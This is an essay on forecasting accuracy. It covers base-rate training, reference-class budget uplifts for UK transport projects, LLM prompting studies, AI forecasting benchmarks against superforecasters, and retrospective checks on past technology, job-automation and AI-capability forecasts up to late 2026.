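In these problems the experimenter supplies the base rate and there is one correct answer, whereas a forecaster has to find a base rate, decide whether it applies, and wait to see what happens.

### Training forecasters

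The best evidence on whether people can learn to use base rates comes from the Good Judgment Project, a group led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania. It entered a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and most had studied beyond it. The project randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

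According to Mellers and colleagues, the training encouraged forecasters to use reference classes and to average their estimates when they had several. A later version used the mnemonic CHAMPS KNOW, in which the C stood for "comparison classes". For example, to forecast whether a president will lose office this year, a trained forecaster would first ask how often presidents in a similar position had lost office within a year, before considering the news.

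*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed all four years of the tournament. The training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with the control group, a small gain, but one that took less than an hour of training. A forecaster who would otherwise have scored 0.20 would have scored between about 0.178 and 0.188. The advantage lasted through each tournament year. Nobody knows how long it would have lasted without a refresher, because the project taught an updated version every year.

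The trials can't show how much of the gain came from base rates, because every trained forecaster received all ten parts of CHAMPS KNOW, including advice on updating forecasts and reviewing past mistakes. Chang and colleagues called for research to separate the effects of the parts. The effect of the base-rate advice alone could be well below 6 percent.

### Budgets for railways and roads

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a procedure for public budgets. An analyst collects past projects of the same type and records the percentage by which each one exceeded the budget set when the government decided to build. If half the projects overran by 40 percent or less, a new project needs 40 percent added to its estimate for an even chance of staying within budget. For an 80 percent chance, the government adds the overrun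 that 80 percent of past projects stayed below. Planners call the added percentage an uplift.

In 2003, the UK Treasury began requiring explicit adjustments for "optimism bias" in its Green Book, the official guide to appraising public spending. Consultants derived the adjustments from a review of 50 large public projects. The starting adjustments were as high as 44 percent for ordinary civil engineering and 200 percent for equipment and software development, and officials could reduce them by showing that they had dealt with particular risks. In 2004, the Department for Transport published uplifts to cost estimates that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI had calculated for transport projects. Road projects needed an uplift of 15 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 32 percent for an 80 percent chance. For rail, the corresponding uplifts were 40 and 57 percent, based on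 46 past projects.

Planners first used the transport uplifts that October, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The consultants removed the contingency and applied the rail uplifts to the rest, which gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. They warned that both figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects the government had decided to build, and this one was at an earlier stage.

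Edinburgh's trams opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The base-rate estimate was closer than the promoters' own but still far too low. The comparison is rough because the city built only parts of two planned lines. Crossrail, the railway under central London, also had a reference class forecast. It cost nearly £19 billion, against a budget of about £15 billion.

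Two overruns don't refute the method, since one project in five should exceed a budget set to have an 80 percent chance of being enough, even if the uplifts are exactly right. A better test needs many projects, and Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke ran one in 2016 using records of real projects. They found that reference class forecasts predicted both cost and duration better than the usual project-management methods did. It is much less clear that the UK's adoption of uplifts improved later public estimates, because no government has assigned uplifts to projects at random, and large projects take so long that few complete before-and-after comparisons exist.

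Flyvbjerg argued that promoters often underestimate costs deliberately to get their projects approved. If they know that the Treasury will add 40 percent, they can start from a lower figure so that the uplift corrects nothing. The same could happen to AI forecasts if people learn that a ministry automatically discounts every prediction from a technology company.

### Prompting language models

Researchers can test the advice far more easily on a language model, because they can ask it the same question with and without an instruction to use base rates. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, with 38 prompts, four models and 100 yes-or-no questions. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now two years old. The questions all resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended,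 so no model could have memorised the answers.

In the control prompt, Schoenegger and colleagues asked only for a probability. In one of the others, they first asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" and told the model to adjust from there. In another, they asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, much like the counts that help people with the cab problem. They compared each prompt's Brier score with the control's on the same question and model.

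| Prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | p-value | Change, simpler analysis | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of 100 similar cases | −0.014 | 0.77 | −0.019 | 0.02 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 0.77 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 | 0.77 | −0.009 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | below 0.001 | +0.025 | 0.04 |

A negative change is an improvement. The p-values measure how easily chance could produce such a difference if the prompt had no effect, corrected for testing 37 prompts at once. The two base-rate prompts at the top pass the usual threshold of 0.05 only in the simpler analysis, which treats all the forecasts as independent. They aren't, because different models tend to make large errors on the same questions. In the main analysis, which accounts for this, the gains could easily be due to chance.

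If the simpler figure for "base rate first" is right, that prompt improved the models' average score by about 7 percent, similar to what the human volunteers gained from an hour's training. Schoenegger and colleagues then ran a second study with longer prompts and two additional models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering. This time, asking for a base rate and then step-by-step reasoning made no measurable difference. None of the 18 longer prompts reliably helped, and one written by expert forecasters made the models' forecasts significantly worse.

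The harm from the Bayesian prompt is better established than any of the gains. The harm is surprising because Bayesian reasoning is the textbook way to combine a base rate with other evidence. The prompt did make the models bolder, with forecasts an average of 20 percentage points from 50 percent, compared with 13 for the control. But boldness alone can't explain the harm, since asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the models bolder and, if anything, slightly more accurate. The models may have invented figures for the strength of the evidence and then calculated correctly from them, as an analyst can also do with a spreadsheet.

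These models also had to recall base rates from memory, because the prompts gave them no data or news. Modern forecasting systems look things up. When Metaculus, a forecasting platform, surveyed the builders of bots in its autumn 2025 tournament, 40 percent of the top 15 prizewinners said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 percent of the lower half of the winners. This is only weak evidence that base rates help when they come from real data, because the best builders probably did many other things better too.

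### AI forecasters against skilled people

The Good Judgment Project called the most accurate 2 percent or so of its volunteers each year "superforecasters", and AI forecasts are now usually compared with theirs. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, makes this comparison on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half the questions are drawn from data series, such as whether a French weather station will be warmer in a week, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model tested, GPT-4.5. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, called the gap modest.

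The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap had closed by July 2026. A test for a difference in accuracy between the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to think that they differed. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

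As the pseudonymous analyst Dominus explains in *The Copier Line* (2026), the human sample is small and old, consisting of 39 superforecasters who each answered once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 521 of their data questions had resolved, but only 57 of their market questions had. The AI systems answered later questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two groups. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the original trials had found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

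The data questions almost entirely test the use of base rates. For example, a system can look up how often the temperature rose over past weeks in December and answer with that frequency. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage on these questions, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on them in its preliminary table in July.

Market questions need more judgment, but forecasters see a recent market price, which is a strong hint. Dominus calculated that an entrant who copied that price would score about 71, on a scale where 100 is perfect and answering "50 percent" every time scores 50. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 68 when they saw the price and 52 when they didn't, so most of their apparent skill came from the market. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

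Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested separately, without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand, and both pass that test. This is reasonable for the superforecasters but too generous to Cassi's system, which people singled out because it already topped the same table.

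Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human sample by recruiting professional forecasters for each round of FutureEval, its tournament for bots. It hides their forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots averaged −1.25 points (zero is a draw), with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference was not significant (p = 0.247).

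On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70 percent, a score of −1.25 means that the bots gave it about 69 percent. A year earlier, the bots scored −20 on 93 questions, which corresponds to about 57 percent. The intervals for the two scores don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

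The summer round was closer still. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the ten best bots at −0.26 against ten professionals, with a p-value of 0.935. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot, whereas nine had done so in the spring. Quality mattered more than numbers, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12. In August, AI systems also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, although the contest had not yet finished when de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported it. (He works with a company that makes one of the systems.)

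The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on questions like these. None of these contests compared the same system with and without base rates, so they don't show how much base rates contribute to its accuracy. Metaculus does give its own bots this advice, telling them in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

### Short-run questions with many precedents

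That advice works well when little changes before the deadline. The questions in the IARPA tournament usually closed within a year, and those in FutureEval's spring round within about five months. Many had close precedents, such as earlier elections or the same company's sales in previous quarters. Frequent results also let people and AI developers find out which base rates work and correct the ones that don't.

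Skill at these questions may not carry over to harder ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that about a year ago AI systems did markedly worse on questions about what would happen if another event came first, and that even the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Over ten years, the base rate can change, and a forecaster who assumes the status quo will continue has many more chances to be wrong.

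Flyvbjerg's work is the main exception to the short forecasting horizon, since a railway can take more than a decade to plan and build. But he could calculate base rates from 46 earlier rail projects. An analyst estimating how many accountants will have jobs in 2036 must wait just as long for the result and doesn't have 46 earlier cases of AI entering a profession to draw on.

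## How earlier technology forecasts and policy claims turned out

Many people in the 1960s and 1970s made forecasts for the year 2000, and researchers have since checked them. The main published success rates range from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the graders counted as a success.

### The hundred forecasts in The Year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half arrived in time. The share was about 80 percent in computing and communication, and below about 50 percent in every other field.

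*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges with scientific backgrounds rated 100 forecasts on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45 passed, meaning their average rating was 2 or better. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread business use of computers. Among the worst were mining with nuclear explosives and human hibernation for months or years.

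Albright attributed the gap between fields to the fact that computing and communication equipment had been getting cheaper and more capable for years before 1967 and continued to do so afterwards. Lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the improvement going. He advised forecasters to look for such trends.

That advice is sensible, but lasting trends are much easier to identify afterwards. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler pointed to the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938 and 18,000 for astronauts in orbit. That also looked like a sustained trend, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in 1970. Some of the computing forecasts were also fairly safe, since many large companies already had a computer in 1967.

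Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident even so. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. This is loosely worded, but Muehlhauser found a good reason to take it at face value. The book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on, or probabilities of 17 to 83 percent. The main hundred should therefore have been above 83 percent. If they gave every forecast 90 percent and 45 came true, their Brier score was

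$$0.45\times(1-0.9)^2+0.55\times(0-0.9)^2=0.45$$

Someone who answered "50 percent" a hundred times would have scored 0.25.

### Trends, experts and long horizons

The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of how far to trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 reports on subjects ranging from spaceflight to population. Mullins judged 761 of them clear enough to assess and could establish what had happened for 435. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made ten years ahead could miss by up to three years. By that standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 percent) succeeded.

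Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for computer models, 30 percent for scenarios and 16 percent for expert opinion. Subject matter could explain much of the threefold gap between trends and experts, because almost all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964 and the trend forecasts came from just three reports. One of those three, by NASA, had a success rate of 68 percent, while another, on agriculture, had a rate of 20 percent from only ten forecasts. That difference is larger than the one between trends and experts. Trend forecasts are still probably more accurate than expert opinion. An earlier paper, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), also found quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones, although experts did well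 at predicting whether something would happen at all.

The two studies seem to disagree about time horizons. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 38 or 39 percent for forecasts within ten years to 14 percent for longer ones. Mullins found almost no difference, with 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20. However, Mullins had no short forecasts to compare with the long ones. The margin for error also grows with the horizon, so a forecast made 30 years ahead can miss by nine years and still pass. Longer forecasts can therefore miss by many more years than shorter ones and still have the same success rate.

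Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21 percent of the time, but the study doesn't support this for expert opinion. Experts scored 17 percent after Mullins removed some outliers, and the statistical test checked only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing, not whether it did better. Another finding, that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, applies only to events that eventually happened, because only those have a date to compare with the forecast. It leaves out forecasts of things that never happened, such as human hibernation.

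Economic forecasts did worst, at 18 percent, compared with 37 percent for technology forecasts. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal LessWrong post, gives one reader's similar impression of old predictions. Futurists seemed fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, but too optimistic about when and poor at foreseeing the social consequences. Both sources suggest that a forecaster's good record on technical capabilities is not a strong reason to trust their predictions about jobs.

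### Military technology

Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them. The average score was 0.76, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did better than the rest. Forecasts about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

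Kott and Perconti used a lenient standard. They counted a forecast as true if any technologically advanced country had built and tested the system, if a company offered it for sale, or if an army was using it experimentally. This was reasonable because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, but the 0.76 figure therefore measures capability and is almost no guide to deployment. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". They graded the forecasts in 2018, two years before the deadline, which could have counted against some of them.

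The list even includes near-opposite forecasts. One is that a laser on a combat aircraft will destroy other aircraft, and another is that no ground or air platform will carry laser weapons. At least one forecast in a pair like this is likely to earn some credit whatever happens.

| Study | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
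| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 29 years | Tested, on sale or in experimental use anywhere by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

An analyst who wants a base rate for long-range technology forecasts could honestly cite any of these figures, but the choice should depend on the question. Kott and Perconti's standard is close to the right one for judging whether some laboratory will have a working system by a given year, while the lower figures are more relevant to predicting when that will happen.

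### Predictions of when AI would arrive

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. About a third fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made, which gives some support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

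Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert judgment. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, and several AI researchers appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

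Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working toward general AI, 54 percent of the predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. The data can't show which group was more accurate. People who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

Only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and most of the others named dates that hadn't come, so the collection as a whole isn't a record of failure. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, has a median date of 2030 or 2037, depending on how one reads the statements. Given how capable AI systems were by late 2026, those dates look much more plausible than they did in 2012.

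### Why the success rates are hard to use

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 RAND report which predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. The report also predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984. Armies had been using the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's researchers assumed they were misreading the forecast.

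Even when a forecast is precise, the grader has to decide how large an error still counts as a success. A 1980 report predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion, an error of 4 percent.

Hardly any of the forecasts came with a probability, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, to show which forecasts were easy. Open Philanthropy adds that most organisers had no plan to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. It concluded that these exercises teach very little about how accurate long-range forecasting can be, which seems fair.

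People also remember an unrepresentative selection of old forecasts. In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov for predictions he made in 1964, but they selected his hits, so their praise doesn't show how often he was right. Sceptics select failures in the same way. The founders of AI are known for wild optimism, which is fair for a few prominent ones, but Sarma and colleagues note that others were considerably more cautious, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Even a careful search mostly finds forecasts that people chose to publish. AI Impacts found that people who volunteered a prediction about AI tended to name dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

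A list of predictions also leaves out the technologies that forecasters missed. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" chosen by the magazine MIT Technology Review. Only four had reached annual sales above $10 billion, and the magazine had missed eight other technologies with large markets. Kott and Perconti acknowledged that they had left such misses out of their study, though these matter a great deal to an army that might face an unforeseen weapon.

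Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on who grades his predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded a company with him, credited him with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". On a strict reading of the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited, only 4 of the 59 predictions that can be judged are correct, or 7 percent. For example, Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s. Software could barely do this in 2010, so the prediction counts as wrong under strict grading, although phones now do it well. Someone planning a translation business in 2000 might reasonably give it some credit.

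Kurzweil's worst predictions were wrong even under generous grading. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He had rounded the trend up and then assumed it would accelerate. His correct predictions were mostly safer, such as wide use of cochlear implants by 2019.

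Safe predictions can produce a perfect record. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, largely by betting against people who had made extreme claims. His record is useful evidence about extreme claims in general, but someone who followed the same strategy would almost never anticipate a big change.

### The Lighthill report

Most of the forecasts above had little effect on anyone. In 1972, however, the British government's Science Research Council had to decide how much AI research to fund, and it asked James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for advice. John McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. McCarthy was one of the field's founders, so he was hardly neutral, but Lighthill himself described his survey as the view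 of a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

According to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill credited factory automation with real gains and thought computers had helped psychology and neurology. He dismissed the work between these two areas, which aimed at general-purpose intelligent machines. His main technical evidence was that programs which solved small problems failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities grows too quickly. If a robot has ten choices at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans.

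The explosion of possibilities was a real obstacle, known to researchers since the field began, and it meant that the methods of 1972 would not scale up. Lighthill went further and treated the general-purpose robot as a mirage. That conclusion would have required a reason to think that nobody would find better methods. Chess has the same explosion of possibilities, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997. By 2026, general-purpose systems were writing software and proving famous theorems.

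Someone who read Lighthill's evidence and predicted "no general AI before 2000" would have been right. The evidence was good enough to support a forecast for the next couple of decades, which a research council could have used, but not a judgment with no time limit.

The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities until the government began a large new computing programme in 1983. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave Lighthill an early indication of what it expected. The cuts might therefore have come without his report, though Agar notes that people have often treated it as a major cause of the slowdown. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was a predictable choice of critic. The council did publish replies in the same volume as the report, Lighthill,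 Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*, including one from Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher.

### The claim that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published a paper estimating that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within "a decade or two". Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, used their method in 2015 to suggest that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk. The White House's economists drew on the paper in 2016. Many people took the 47 percent estimate to mean that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

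Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then took nine ratings from a US government database, covering what they considered the main obstacles to automation, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a statistical model relating these ratings to the 70 judgments and used it to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations could be automated.

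Frey and Osborne reached their 47 percent figure by adding up the employment in every occupation that scored above 70 percent. Accountants and auditors scored 94 percent, so all of them were counted, while an occupation at 69 percent would have added nothing to the total. The score is the model's estimate of the probability that the expert group would have called an occupation automatable, not the chance that a worker in it will lose their job by a certain date. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Readers who treated 47 percent as a forecast of job losses added assumptions about cost, regulation and demand that the paper did not contain.

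In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn re-estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation and got 9 percent for the United States. They used a survey of what individual workers do, because two people with the same job title can have different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, for example, but only about a quarter of people in that job did it with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

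The lower figure, 9 percent, became the standard rebuttal, and people often gave it too much weight. Arntz and colleagues used workers' tasks to predict Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and had no new evidence about what computers could do. Predictions of this kind tend to move toward the middle of the range, which leaves fewer workers above a 70 percent cut-off. In 2017 the consultancy PwC also used data on individual workers' tasks, but changed the statistical method and got 38 percent. Because reasonable choices of method can move the estimate from 9 to 38 percent, a minister shouldn't base a budget on either figure.

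Thirteen years later, US employment is well above its 2013 level. The number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024. So far, this refutes the popular version of the claim but not the paper, which was about technical potential over a period that could run to 2033. Frey and Osborne may even have underestimated some capabilities. They treated originality as an obstacle to automation, but within ten years AI systems were writing essays and producing illustrations on request.

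### The advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

Hinton had good evidence for part of this. Error rates in recognising everyday photographs had fallen sharply since 2012, and in the same month as his talk Google researchers published a system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs about as well as specialists. But he also had to assume that the same would soon hold for every kind of scan, that hospitals and regulators would let software work alone, and that radiologists did little besides interpret images. The last assumption was the easiest to check. Researchers tracked radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals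 and found that they spent only about 36 percent of their time interpreting images.

No country stopped training radiologists, but some students took this kind of prediction seriously. In a Canadian survey published in 2019, about one in six medical students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they had ruled it out because they were worried about AI.

The technology did improve. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that reported in 2023, radiologists working with AI found at least as many cancers as pairs of radiologists without it, with 44 percent fewer scan readings. Yet US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, and average pay was nearly 50 percent higher than in 2015. When Hinton's ten-year deadline passed in November 2026, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. He had told the New York Times in 2025 that he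 had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Specialist training in radiology takes five years in Britain, so a health ministry that had followed the advice in 2016 would have started to run short of new radiologists in the early 2020s. The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents the profession, estimated that in 2024 Britain already had 29 percent fewer radiologists than it needed.

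## Forecasts of AI capability compared with results

AI forecasts made since 2022 are easier to score than the old forecasts for the year 2000, because many give probabilities for results on named tests. On most of those tests, AI improved faster than nearly everyone expected.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century, including the chance of human extinction. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

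By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

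| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Under the logarithmic score, the superforecasters' average penalty on these four results is about 2.6 and the experts' is about 1.6. A forecaster who gave each result a 50% chance would have had an average penalty of 0.7.

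The four failures were not independent. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about a month after the tournament closed. A forecaster who misjudged the pace of improvement would have missed all four.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so the AI results don't show that people always underestimate how fast technology moves. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups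 were about equally accurate.

Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change works well on such questions but would have done very badly on MATH, so its good average performance is no reason to use it to forecast AI.

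### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In summer 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half, neither of which the median shows.

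A survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025 asked for forecasts of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent just after the survey closed, about five years early.

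A commenter pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the previous leaders had each solved a different one, for a total of three. With so few problems, a score of 33 percent is compatible with a true success rate of about 15 to 58 percent. The forecast question was also about the best score by any model, which favours lucky runs. The forecast was probably too low, but the evidence is too weak to support a figure as precise as five years.

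The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later survey about METR's 80 percent time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the horizon had risen by most of the amount that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year, and had slightly exceeded the public's forecast.

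The panel's dates for AGI stayed far off. The institute set a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. People will quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but half of 80 percent is only a 40 percent chance by then. The chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. (Both inputs are medians across the panel, so this is approximate.)

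Superforecasters gave 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts forecast. In 2022 superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts, so at least some of them seem to have learned from the error in the earlier forecasts.

### Famous open problems in mathematics

In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that included a question about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The median answer was around 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by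 the time of the survey.

OpenAI's systems seem to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day, 28 years before the researchers' median forecast.

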